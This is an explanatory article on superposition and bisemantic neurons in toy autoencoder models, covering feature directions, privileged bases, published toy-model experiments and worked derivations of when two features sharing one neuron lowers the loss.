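# Superposition and bisemantic neurons in toy models: counting the features a neuron carries when features fire at unequal rates

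## Features, neurons and superposition

In an artificial neural network, superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a dog's snout in a photograph or a French word in a sentence. A layer is a list of numbers that the network computes from its input, and its dimension is the length of the list. If a layer of 500 numbers represents 2,000 features, the features have to share numbers, so a single number stands for several features.

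This subject is part of interpretability, the research that tries to explain what a network computes by examining its internal parts. A natural part to start with is the neuron, which is roughly one number in a layer. The value of that number on a given input is the neuron's activation. Many neurons have a plain meaning. For example, a neuron's activation may be high for curves of a certain orientation and low for nearly everything else.

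Other neurons are harder to label. InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, contains a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle visual property. They rejected the idea after using feature visualization, a technique that generates images to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, or shiny car fronts, but nothing common to both. The same neuron also responds to cats' legs. Whether it carries two features or three depends on whether a cat's face and a cat's legs count as one feature, and nobody has a list of the correct features for a network trained on photographs.

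Shared neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which a researcher cannot consider one at a time.

### Features as directions

Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network may pick up but no human has yet noticed. They leaned towards the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they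 acknowledged that this is slightly circular. The problem doesn't arise in a toy model, a very small network trained on artificial data, because the experimenter defines each coordinate of the input as one feature.

The activations of a layer with *m* numbers are a point in an *m*-dimensional space, the activation space. The working assumption of most research on superposition is that each feature has its own direction in this space. If feature 1 has the value x₁ and the direction w₁, feature 2 has the value x₂ and the direction w₂, and so on, then the activations are the sum

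h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The assumption covers only the step from features to activations. Before that step, detecting a snout from raw pixels may take a lot of non-linear computation.

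A feature's firing rate *p* is the probability that it is non-zero on a given input. Papers often give the sparsity S = 1 − p instead, so a feature with a sparsity of 99% fires on one input in a hundred. Low firing rates are a reasonable assumption, since most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head and most words in a text do not refer to any particular celebrity. A feature's importance *I* is the weight of its reconstruction error in the training loss, which training minimizes. Firing rate and importance are easy to confuse because both increase a feature's contribution to the total loss, but they can vary independently, so a rare feature can still be important.

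The simplest way to read a feature from the layer is to take the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. This works perfectly when the directions are orthogonal (at right angles). When they are not, active features change the readings of other features, and this error is called interference. Suppose feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If only feature 2 is active, with value 1, the activations are (0.6, 0.8), and the reading for feature 1 is 0.6 when it should be 0.

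A space of *m* dimensions has at most *m* mutually orthogonal directions, so representing more than *m* features always causes some interference. But the number of *nearly* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with *m*, so a wide layer can hold a very large number of features with little interference between any two.

### When a coordinate is a neuron

The rough definition of a neuron as one number in a layer is too loose, because in some layers, such as a word embedding, the individual numbers have no special status. One could apply an invertible transformation, such as a rotation, to every embedding and undo it in the weights of the next layer. The network would compute exactly what it did before, but every coordinate of the embedding would represent something different, so the question of what a particular coordinate represents has no fixed answer.

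An activation function removes this freedom. The usual choice in this literature is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if the point is first rotated by 45 degrees, to about (1.41, 0), ReLU doesn't change it, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the choice of axes. Penalizing the sum of the absolute activations during training (an L1 penalty) has a similar effect, because that sum is 1 for the point (1, 0) but about 1.41 after the point is rotated by 45 degrees.

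Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for a coordinate in one. Their simplest toy model has no activation function on its hidden layer, the small middle layer where features share dimensions. The model can exhibit superposition, but strictly it has no neurons, because rotating the layer's axes changes how many features each coordinate carries. Counting features per neuron requires adding a ReLU or an L1 penalty to that layer.

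A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. How closely they align in large networks is still an open question, and it would be too strong to say that neurons in general are uninterpretable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, where an activation function acts on each coordinate, are as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders. Researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks, to break activations down into a larger set of rarely active directions because they expected neurons to be a poor basis.

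### Superposition and polysemanticity

A neuron is monosemantic if it carries one feature and polysemantic if it carries more than one. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) adds that the features must be unrelated, which excludes a neuron that responds to several breeds of dog. Whether features are unrelated is a matter of judgement for photographs, but it is clear when the input features are independent random variables that do not interact in the process that generates the data. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that one can confidently call a neuron that combines such features polysemantic. The features in toy models usually meet these conditions by design.

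"Polysemantic" and "in superposition" describe different things, though people often use them as synonyms. Polysemanticity is a property of a neuron, and one can observe it by checking what the neuron responds to. Superposition, a property of a layer, explains some cases of polysemanticity.

In a layer of neurons, superposition does imply polysemanticity. Every feature that the layer represents must move at least one neuron, so if there are more features than neurons, at least two features must meet on the same neuron somewhere. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this argument from the pigeonhole principle. The implication does not run the other way. Lawrence Chan, in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, describes three ways for a neuron to be polysemantic without superposition:

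- A network may give its features orthogonal directions that do not line up with the neuron axes, so that each neuron mixes several features although no two directions overlap.
- It may represent features non-linearly, so that a feature corresponds to no single direction that a neuron could match.
- It may memorise its training data in something like a lookup table, with a code that contains no meaningful features at all.

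If two neurons each represent one feature and the feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the features become misaligned with the neurons, and both neurons respond to both features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the directions are still orthogonal and that reversing the rotation recovers both features. They therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, which a rotation cannot change. They also require that a single decoder (a procedure for reading features back) recover every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance. Their definition can apply even when there are no more features than dimensions, so they count features per dimension separately. The more common definition requires more features than dimensions, along directions that are not all orthogonal.

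Chan does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real network, and he thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. But given his distinction between the two, finding that a neuron carries two features does not establish whether its layer is in superposition. Establishing that requires counting the features that the whole layer represents or comparing their directions.

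### Bisemantic neurons

A bisemantic neuron carries exactly two unrelated features. This is a working definition of an uncommon word, as researchers normally use only "monosemantic" and "polysemantic". A separate word is useful because two is the smallest number of features that can share a neuron, and the arithmetic of sharing is simplest in that case.

The two features can push the neuron in opposite directions. Suppose feature A has a weight of +1 on the neuron and feature B has a weight of −1. When only A is active, with value 0.7, the neuron's value is +0.7. When only B is active, with the same value, the neuron's value is −0.7, so its sign shows which feature is present. If both are equally active, they cancel and the neuron's value is zero, the same as when neither is active. Two features on one axis with opposite signs are called an antipodal pair.

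Alternatively, both features can push the neuron the same way, as cat faces and car fronts do in InceptionV1. With weights of +1 and +1, an activation of 0.7 could mean either feature, but the activations of neighbouring neurons can distinguish them. For example, in a layer with two neurons and three features, A might activate only the left neuron, B only the right one, and C both equally. The left neuron then carries A and C and the right one B and C, so each is bisemantic. When only one feature is active, the pattern across the two neurons identifies it. But when A and B fire together at equal strength, they produce the same pattern as C.

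The nearest established terms are negative and positive interference, from Elhage and colleagues. In their toy models, the final readout passes through a ReLU. When A is active and B is not, A can push the reading for B below or above zero. The ReLU sets a negative reading to zero, which is correct, so the interference causes no error. A positive reading passes through, and the output wrongly shows some B. A negative bias, which lowers the reading before the ReLU, can remove a small false reading but also shrinks the true ones.

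A ReLU on the shared neuron itself sets the neuron's negative values to zero, so in an opposed pair the feature with the negative weight produces no activation when it fires alone. A researcher who looked only at activations would take such a neuron for monosemantic. Activations show both features only in layers that keep both signs, such as one whose axes are special because of an L1 penalty. In ReLU layers, one has to look at the weights to see that the neuron carries both.

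### Why rare activity makes sharing cheap

An antipodal pair fails only when both of its features are active on the same input. If each feature fires 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are active on 1 input in 10,000. Exactly one is active on 198 inputs in 10,000, and the readout can be correct on all of those. The network can therefore represent a second feature with the same neuron and make an error on only 1 of the 199 inputs where at least one feature is active. If each feature fired half the time, both would be active on a quarter of all inputs, which is a third of those where at least one is active.

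This depends partly on the features firing independently. If two features each fire on 1% of inputs but always together, they collide every time either is present. It also matters whether the features push the neuron in the same direction. If they do, and there is only one neuron, either feature can be mistaken for the other whenever it appears, even if they rarely fire together. Sharing a neuron in this way causes little error only when the features can be told apart using other neurons.

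Across a whole layer, the same reasoning requires that few features be active at any moment. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* describes a regime with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. Compressed sensing, an old result from signal processing, makes this plausible. It shows that one can often recover a list of numbers from a shorter summary if nearly all the numbers are zero, although this isn't possible in general.

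### The origin of the toy-model approach

The idea that one unit might represent several features is much older than the experiments. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* traces it to connectionist writing such as Hinton's 1981 work, and notes a parallel in neuroscience, where researchers study nerve cells with "mixed selectivity". Olah and colleagues were already using the word "superposition" in 2020 for the presumed explanation of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, but as far as Elhage and colleagues knew, nobody had unambiguously shown it happening.

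The experimental line of work began with *Toy Models of Superposition*, which appeared in September 2022 and came mainly from the AI company Anthropic. Elhage and colleagues trained very small ReLU networks to compress artificial features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. In the first experiment, they gave a network five features of differing importance and a two-dimensional layer. When the features were almost always active, the network gave one dimension to each of the two most important features and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features, arranged in two antipodal pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. A purely linear network does not benefit from sharing dimensions in this way at any level of sparsity.

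Another version of the model had a ReLU on the hidden layer, which gave it real neurons. Some neurons were monosemantic and others polysemantic in the same network, and more were polysemantic when features were rarer. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from these toy models to real networks.

Later work has varied the set-up to see which findings depend on it. A month afterwards, Scherlis and colleagues replaced the reconstruction task with one in which a few neurons have to approximate a computation that would otherwise take many. The details changed, but the broad pattern was the same. The most important features each got their own dimension, the least important were not represented, and those in between shared dimensions when the features were sparse enough.

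## Building a toy model whose features are known

The standard toy model, from Elhage and colleagues, compresses a list of *n* artificial feature values into a hidden layer of *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and is trained to reconstruct the original list.

### The procedure

1. **Generate inputs.** For each feature, independently draw a value that is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The resulting list is the input x.
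2. **Compress.** Multiply x by a matrix W with *m* rows and *n* columns, which gives the hidden layer h = Wx. Column *i* of W is the direction wᵢ of feature *i*, so h is again the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …
3. **Reconstruct.** Compute x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so entry *i* of Wᵀh is the dot product of h with wᵢ. The bias b is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature.
4. **Measure the error and adjust.** The loss is the average over inputs of the sum I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + …, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. Change W and b slightly to reduce it, and repeat with fresh inputs.

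The final ReLU makes sharing a dimension worthwhile. In an antipodal pair, two equally important features share a single hidden dimension, with weights +1 and −1. When one feature fires alone, the ReLU sets the other's negative output to zero. Without the ReLU, the model outputs (x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁), and the squared errors add up to x₁² + x₂² on every input. Ignoring the second feature would give a squared error of only x₂². So with a linear output, this pair never has a lower error than dropping a feature, however rarely the two fire.

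One use of the bias is to supply the best constant guess for a feature that the model does not represent, which is the feature's average value, p/2. This reduces the mean squared error from p/3 to p/3 − p²/4. The error falls by three quarters when the feature is always active (p = 1), but by less than 1% when the feature fires 1% of the time.

A negative bias removes small false readings. In a regular pentagon of directions with length 1, a feature with value 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 would remove these but also reduce the true reading to 0.69. Longer directions can compensate for this reduction. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the true reading is 1 and the false ones are zero. But the correction is exact only for features with value 1, and a feature with value 0.5 gets a reading of about 0.28. The pentagons that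 Elhage and colleagues trained have slightly negative biases and lengthened directions.

### What the model learns as features become rarer

Two quantities summarise a trained model. The first is the length of wᵢ, which is close to 1 if the model represents feature *i* and close to 0 if it does not. The second shows whether the feature shares its dimension, and is the sum of the squared projections of every other feature's direction onto the direction of wᵢ. This sum is 0 if the feature has a dimension to itself. A sum of 1 or more means that the other features together can move the reading as strongly as feature *i* can.

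For their main sweep, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions. They gave feature i an importance of 0.7^i, so each feature matters 30% less than the one before. They varied the firing rate, which all features shared, and compared the model with a linear version without the final ReLU. *Toy Model of Superposition*, an unofficial browser version, lets readers train the same model at firing rates from 1 down to 0.001.

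The linear model always learns the five most important features, in orthogonal directions, and sets the biases of the other fifteen to their average values. If it trains well enough, the firing rate doesn't change the solution. The ReLU model learns the same solution when every feature is always active. As features fire less often, it represents more of them by letting their directions overlap. The less important features start sharing dimensions first, in antipodal pairs, while the most important ones keep their own. At high sparsity, every feature shares dimensions, other arrangements replace the pairs, and positive interference and negative biases appear.

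A larger model with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave essentially the same results. Feature importance fell more slowly in this model, as 0.9^i. At the original rate, the last of the 80 features would have had less than a trillionth of the importance of the first. Several outside researchers, including people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research, reported in comments published with the paper that they had reproduced the basic results.

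Losses measured at different firing rates are not comparable, because changing the firing rate changes the task. A lower loss on sparser data does not mean that the model stores features better.

### Why the basic model has no neurons to count

In the basic model, the number of non-zero weights in a row of the trained W doesn't measure how many features that neuron carries, because rotating the hidden layer can change this number without changing the loss.

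Let O be a rotation matrix, so that OᵀO is the identity matrix, and replace W with OW. The output depends on W only through the product WᵀW, and

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

The rotated model therefore gives the same output as the original on every input.

Suppose a model stores four features in two dimensions as two antipodal pairs, with directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each coordinate has two non-zero weights, so both look bisemantic. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the directions are about (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and each coordinate has four non-zero weights. Any rotation that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees gives four. The loss is the same for all these versions, so whether the count is two or four would depend on chance in training.

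A hidden ReLU or an L1 penalty fixes the axes, but weight decay does not, because it penalizes the sum of squared weights, which rotation leaves unchanged. Elhage and colleagues note that an L1 penalty easily removes superposition from their toy models altogether, though with a higher loss. Anyone who uses one to study shared neurons has to keep it weak enough that neurons still share features.

Rotation does not change measurements that use only lengths and angles, including the two used in the sweep. The basic model is therefore adequate for counting the features in a *layer*.

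### The runs with real neurons

To give the model neurons, Elhage and colleagues changed the compression step to h = ReLU(Wx), with no bias. They left the reconstruction step unchanged and used the same W in both steps. The model had 10 features and 5 neurons, and feature i had an importance of 0.75^i. Such small models were hard to train, so for each firing rate shown, they trained 1,000 models and kept the one with the lowest loss.

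The approximate ranges were as follows. The last column adds up the features that the neurons carry.

| Firing rate p | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | none | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2, carrying 3 features | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3, carrying 5 features | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4, carrying 6 features | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | none | 5, carrying 8 features | 8 |
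| 0.04 and below | none | 5, carrying 10 features | 10 |

In the second row, the three most important features have their own neurons and the next three share two neurons. Of those three, two form an antipodal pair and the third is orthogonal to both. If the weights are equal in size, the directions must be (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The hidden ReLU turns these into the patterns (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same code as in the earlier example of two bisemantic neurons. But all three features have a non-zero weight on each neuron, so counting by weights gives three features per neuron, while counting by activations gives two. Elhage and colleagues classified neurons by their weights. Because the two methods can disagree even in a model this small, anyone counting features per neuron has to state which one they use.

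In the last row, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them, so a typical neuron carries four features. Spreading each feature over several neurons therefore quickly raises the number of features per neuron above two. In these runs, sharing did not produce a layer in which every neuron had exactly two features.

The table describes the best solutions found. A single training run may produce a different solution, though according to the paper typical solutions are often similar. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, repeated all the experiments in this part of the paper and reported identical findings.

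A more serious weakness is that restoring a list of numbers requires no non-linear computation in the hidden layer. The ReLU there only restricts how the model can store information, and the model learns to get around this restriction. If the hidden layer has a bias, the model learns positive biases for all the neurons, which keeps them in the range where ReLU changes nothing. Without a hidden bias but with enough features, it can imitate one by averaging over many of them. To the extent that this succeeds, the layer behaves linearly and the neuron axes are no longer special. This is a reason to keep such models small and to check how often the ReLU sets anything to zero.

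The alternative is a task that needs the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues drew non-zero feature values from between −1 and 1 and trained the model to output their absolute values. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a model needs two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons, and a model with 3 features and 6 neurons learned this solution. With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were common, and features shared neurons once they were rare enough. The axes are much more reliable in this model, but counting features is slightly more awkward, because a neuron may carry only the positive or the negative half of a feature.

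### Other choices in the design

Tying the weights, or using the same matrix W to compress and reconstruct, makes it clear which direction belongs to each feature. The absolute-value model used separate matrices, which makes the scale of each neuron's weights arbitrary, because doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. Comparing weights across neurons therefore requires a convention, and Elhage and colleagues rescaled each neuron so that its largest incoming weight had magnitude 1. In the basic model, tying may make little difference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* describes a heuristic analysis with separate matrices in which, for large models, the product of the two still had equal diagonal entries and small off-diagonal entries averaging zero.

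Some variants omit the bias. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) uses tied weights and no bias, with inputs that are symmetric around zero and an odd power in place of the ReLU. Each feature then averages zero, so the model doesn't need a bias to supply a constant guess. The case for keeping the bias is much stronger with non-negative inputs and a ReLU, whether or not I = 1.

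**Binary or graded features.** Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution arbitrary and say that an exponential or power-law distribution would also be natural. Binary features (0 or 1) make the arithmetic simpler because a feature always has the same effect on a neuron when it fires alone. But they also make some codes look better than they are. If feature A has a weight of 1 on a neuron and feature B a weight of 2, binary inputs give the neuron the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a sufficiently flexible decoder could identify all four combinations. With graded inputs, a value of 1 could mean A at full strength or B at half strength, so graded features are a stricter test of whether a neuron can carry both.

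**Independent or co-occurring features.** Independent features are unrealistic. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used binary features that record which words occur in passages of internet text, and found that interference between features that tend to occur together can help the reconstruction. To make artificial features co-occur, one can use a single random draw to decide whether a whole group is active. To make them mutually exclusive, one can activate the group with probability p and then pick one member at random to fire. In a group of four, each feature then fires with probability p/4, so a fair comparison with independent features has to adjust p so that the firing rates match.

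**Equal or unequal importance and firing rates.** If importance and firing rate both vary, it is hard to tell which caused a feature to share a neuron, so it is best to vary one at a time. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, kept importance equal and ran some experiments with equal firing rates and others with rates that fell as a power law. Even when all 10,000 features were statistically identical, with an average of 50 active per input, narrow models represented some features and dropped the rest. Unequal rates are necessary for testing whether a score counts a rarely firing feature as absent, but they also affect what the model learns.

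### Seeds, training time and a control

A number called the seed sets the random weights that training starts from, and different seeds can lead to different solutions. To find the best arrangement, it makes sense to train many models and keep the one with the lowest loss, as in the neuron runs. A study of what training usually produces should instead report the spread over all seeds. Two-dimensional hidden layers need extra attempts, since Elhage and colleagues found them much harder to optimise than three-dimensional ones.

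Seeds particularly affect which features share a neuron. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared ten models per setting by correlating the angles between their feature directions. The average correlation between two models was about 0.17 to 0.18 when the input features were uncorrelated, and 0.80 to 0.92 under the strongest correlation structure. So when features are independent, finding that two of them share a neuron in one model is weak evidence that they would share one in another.

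Stopping training too early can also make features look superposed. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) includes a control with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature can have its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared to be in superposition at a firing rate of 5%, and about 82% at a firing rate of 1%. After 8,000 steps, none did. Rare features appear too rarely in the training data to be learned quickly. In a batch of 1,000 inputs, a feature that fires 1% of the time is active about ten times, and one that fires 0.1% of the time is active about once.

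When features fire at unequal rates, a model's weights for common features may settle while those for rare features are still changing. This difference could be mistaken for an effect of firing rate on how features share neurons. A control model with as many dimensions as features, trained on the same unequal rates, shows how many steps the rarest feature's weights take to settle.

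## When it pays to put two features on one neuron

Sharing a neuron causes errors when the two features fire together, while dropping one feature causes an error whenever that feature fires. Which arrangement has the lower loss depends on how often the features fire and how much each one matters. We can work this out by hand in the smallest toy model, which has two features and one hidden dimension.

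Although this model has no hidden activation function, its one coordinate can be treated as a neuron, because a single dimension cannot rotate. Flipping the sign of both weights doesn't change how many features the coordinate carries.

### Two equally important features

The following derivation is a worked example, not a published finding. It uses the standard toy model with its uniform feature values, and both features have importance 1 and firing rate p.

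Suppose the two features share the dimension as an antipodal pair, with weights +1 and −1 and no bias. The hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The loss is easiest to find by sorting inputs by the number of active features, as Elhage and colleagues do for the general model:

- Neither feature fires, with probability (1 − p)². Both outputs are zero, which is correct.
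- Exactly one fires, with probability 2p(1 − p). Its output is exact, and the ReLU sets the other to zero.
- Both fire, with probability p². If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, then h = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Each output is too low by 0.2.

Whenever both fire, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values, so the squared error is twice the square of that smaller value. The probability that both values exceed t is (1 − t)², which means that the smaller value has the density 2(1 − t). The average of its square is

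∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

The average squared error when both fire is therefore 1/3, and the expected loss of sharing is p²/3.

The alternative is to give the dimension to feature 1, with weights 1 and 0, and to use the bias to output the average value of feature 2. Feature 1 is then always exact, and feature 2 costs p/3 − p²/4, as calculated earlier. Sharing has the lower loss when

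p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4

which simplifies to p < 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.1, sharing costs 0.0033 and dropping a feature costs 0.0308, about nine times as much. At p = 0.8, sharing costs 0.213 and dropping costs 0.107.

Sharing a neuron can be the better choice even when each feature fires on more than half of all inputs, because a collision adds fairly little error when values are graded. The model loses only the smaller value, counted twice, and the smaller of two uniform values is usually small.

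This calculation compares two fixed configurations and doesn't prove that either is the best possible. A small positive bias b improves the shared configuration. Both outputs are too low after a collision, so the bias reduces the loss on those inputs by an amount proportional to b, while adding only about b² per output on the others. Therefore, 4/7 is an estimate of where a trained model should switch, and other choices of weights and biases could change it.

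### When one feature matters less or fires less often

Now let feature 2 have importance r, with feature 1 still at 1. In a collision each feature has the same squared error, 1/6 on average, so sharing costs (1 + r)p²/6. Dropping feature 2 costs r(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing wins when

p < 4r/(2 + 5r)

This gives a threshold of 4/7 again for r = 1 and 0.16 for r = 0.1. A less important feature has to be rarer to be worth storing, because each collision also damages the more important one. If r is greater than 1, feature 1 is the one to consider dropping, and replacing r with 1/r gives the threshold.

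The same formula also gives the range of importances for which sharing a neuron is better at a given firing rate. At p = 0.5, the second feature must be between 0.67 and 1.5 times as important as the first. The range is 0.057 to 17.5 at p = 0.1, and about 0.005 to almost 200 at p = 0.01. So when features are very rare, even large differences in importance hardly affect whether sharing is better.

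If the importances are equal but the firing rates differ, sharing costs p₁p₂/3, and it beats dropping feature 2 when

p₁ + 0.75p₂ < 1

If feature 2 is the rarer one, this condition also guarantees that sharing beats dropping feature 1. Feature 1's firing rate matters more than feature 2's, because the probability of a collision when feature 2 fires is p₁, regardless of how rare feature 2 is. Suppose feature 1 fires on half of all inputs and feature 2 on 1%. Sharing gives a loss of about 0.0017 and dropping feature 2 gives 0.0033, so the neuron should carry both. If feature 1 fires 90% of the time, sharing is still better when feature 2 fires 5% of the time (0.0150 against 0.0160), but not when it fires 20% of the time (0.060 against 0.057).

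If the features also differ in importance, sharing the neuron beats dropping feature 2 when 2(1 + r)p₁ + 3rp₂ < 4r, where p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of inputs on which features 1 and 2 fire, and r is feature 2's importance divided by feature 1's. A very rare feature with a tenth of its partner's importance is therefore worth adding only if the partner fires on less than about 18% of inputs.

### The published phase diagrams

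In physics, a phase diagram maps the conditions under which a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Elhage and colleagues drew similar diagrams for features, showing when a feature is absent, shares a dimension, or has a dimension to itself.

For two features in one dimension, "Toy Models of Superposition" fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied that of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the firing rate of both from 1 down to 0.01. It trained ten models at each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and plotted the average of the rest. For a theoretical plot, it calculated the losses of three configurations, with weights [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], and showed the best at each point. Both plots have a region where the features share the dimension and regions where one feature takes all of it.

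The worked example gives the same kind of map. Sharing has the lowest loss in a wedge whose tip is at r = 1 and p = 4/7, where all three configurations have the same loss. The wedge widens as the features become rarer, and below p = 0.16 it covers all importances from 0.1 to 10.

The second pair of diagrams is for three features in two dimensions. Two features have importance 1, and the importance of the third, "extra" feature varies. The theoretical diagram has four candidate solutions. The model can ignore the extra feature, ignore one of the others, pair the extra feature with one of the others, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension.

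The two-feature formulas are enough to compare these candidates. If the extra feature is less important than the others, it is the one to pair or ignore, and the threshold is 4r/(2 + 5r), as before. If it is more important, it gets its own dimension, and the other two share the second dimension whenever p is below 4/7, regardless of r. In the one-dimensional case, by contrast, a feature 100 times as important as the other keeps the only dimension to itself unless the firing rate is below about 2%.

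Elhage and colleagues left out a fifth candidate, in which all three features overlap. If the directions form an equilateral triangle, any feature that fires alone is still read exactly, because its effect on the other two readings is negative. With uniform values, a collision between two features adds an average loss of 1/8, compared with 1/3 for an antipodal pair, but three pairs can now collide instead of one. When firing rates are low enough to ignore triple collisions, the total loss is about 3p²/8 for the triangle and p²/3 for the arrangement with one antipodal pair, so the pair is slightly better. For on/off features the triangle is better, with a loss of 1.5p² compared with 2p² for the pair. Elhage and colleagues elsewhere call the triangle the optimal strategy for three equal features, but by this arithmetic that depends on how the feature values are distributed.

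### Why sharing appears abruptly

When p rises above 4/7, sharing the neuron gives a higher loss than dropping a feature. The lowest achievable loss is continuous at that point, but its slope falls from 0.38 to 0.05 and the best second weight jumps from −1 to 0. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of change first-order. They use "phase change" for any discontinuous change, not in the stricter physical sense that requires an infinitely large system.

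Comparing a few hand-picked configurations cannot show that the best weight jumps from 0 to −1, however, because it might change gradually through values that nobody tested. Ruling this out requires the loss for every possible pair of weights. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, calculated this loss for the model without a bias. He treated the features' zero values as spikes in the probability distribution and replaced the ReLU by integrating only over the inputs where its argument is positive.

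The calculation revealed a solution beyond the three candidates. When both features are important and fire often, both weights can be about 1/√2 with the same sign, which McGrath called the "confused feature" regime. The model then outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2 for both features, so if feature 1 fires alone with value 0.8, both outputs are 0.4. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised this could be a solution when the features are uncorrelated.

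*Exact Phase Transitions in TMS* (Gerraty, 2023) works out the same bias-free model in full for equally important features. Apart from sign flips, the model has two local minima at every firing rate, the averaging solution and an antipodal pair. The weights in the antipodal pair are slightly larger than 1 in size, and the square of each is (8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p). The two solutions have equal loss at a firing rate of about 0.582 (a sparsity of 0.418), and the antipodal pair has lower loss below that rate.

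Gerraty's threshold is close to 4/7 because it comes from the same calculation, with the antipodal weights adjusted to their best values, which raises the threshold slightly. The calculation is otherwise the same because the averaging solution has the same loss, p/3 − p²/4, as dropping one feature and outputting its mean. The two features are independent and have the same variance, so keeping their average leaves as much variance unexplained as keeping only one of them. Averaging needs no bias to reach this loss, because its errors already average zero.

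In this model, the best solution jumps from two weights of the same sign to two of opposite signs. A gradual change would have to take one weight through zero, where the model outputs nothing for that feature and the loss is at least p/3. At the crossover, p/3 is 0.194, well above the loss of about 0.109 at both minima.

Because of this barrier, training that starts with two small weights of the same sign and moves downhill in small steps ends up averaging the features, even at firing rates where the antipodal pair is much better. McGrath noted that near a phase change, far fewer starting points may lead to the best solution than to a worse one. So a single trained model that doesn't share a neuron between features is poor evidence that sharing wouldn't lower the loss.

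In McGrath's calculation, some minima move smoothly as sparsity changes, which he thinks explains why the diagram from trained models is blurry near the point where the three regions meet. With a bias added, dropping a feature gives the same loss as averaging the two if they are equally important. If one feature matters less, dropping it gives a lower loss, because averaging degrades both equally.

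### The fourth-moment threshold

Scherlis and colleagues found a different kind of threshold in their model of computation, which they could solve for any number of features. The threshold depends on the kurtosis k, which is a feature's average fourth power divided by the square of its average second power. A feature with mean zero has high kurtosis if it is usually near zero and occasionally large. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

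The target in this model is the weighted sum v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the model adds up the neurons and a bias. With two features and one neuron, the neuron computes

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂

The last term does not belong in the target, but it is zero unless both features fire. If both features have variance 1 and importance 1, the expected loss with the best bias is

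(k − 1)[(w₁² − 1)² + (w₂² − 1)²] + 4w₁²w₂²

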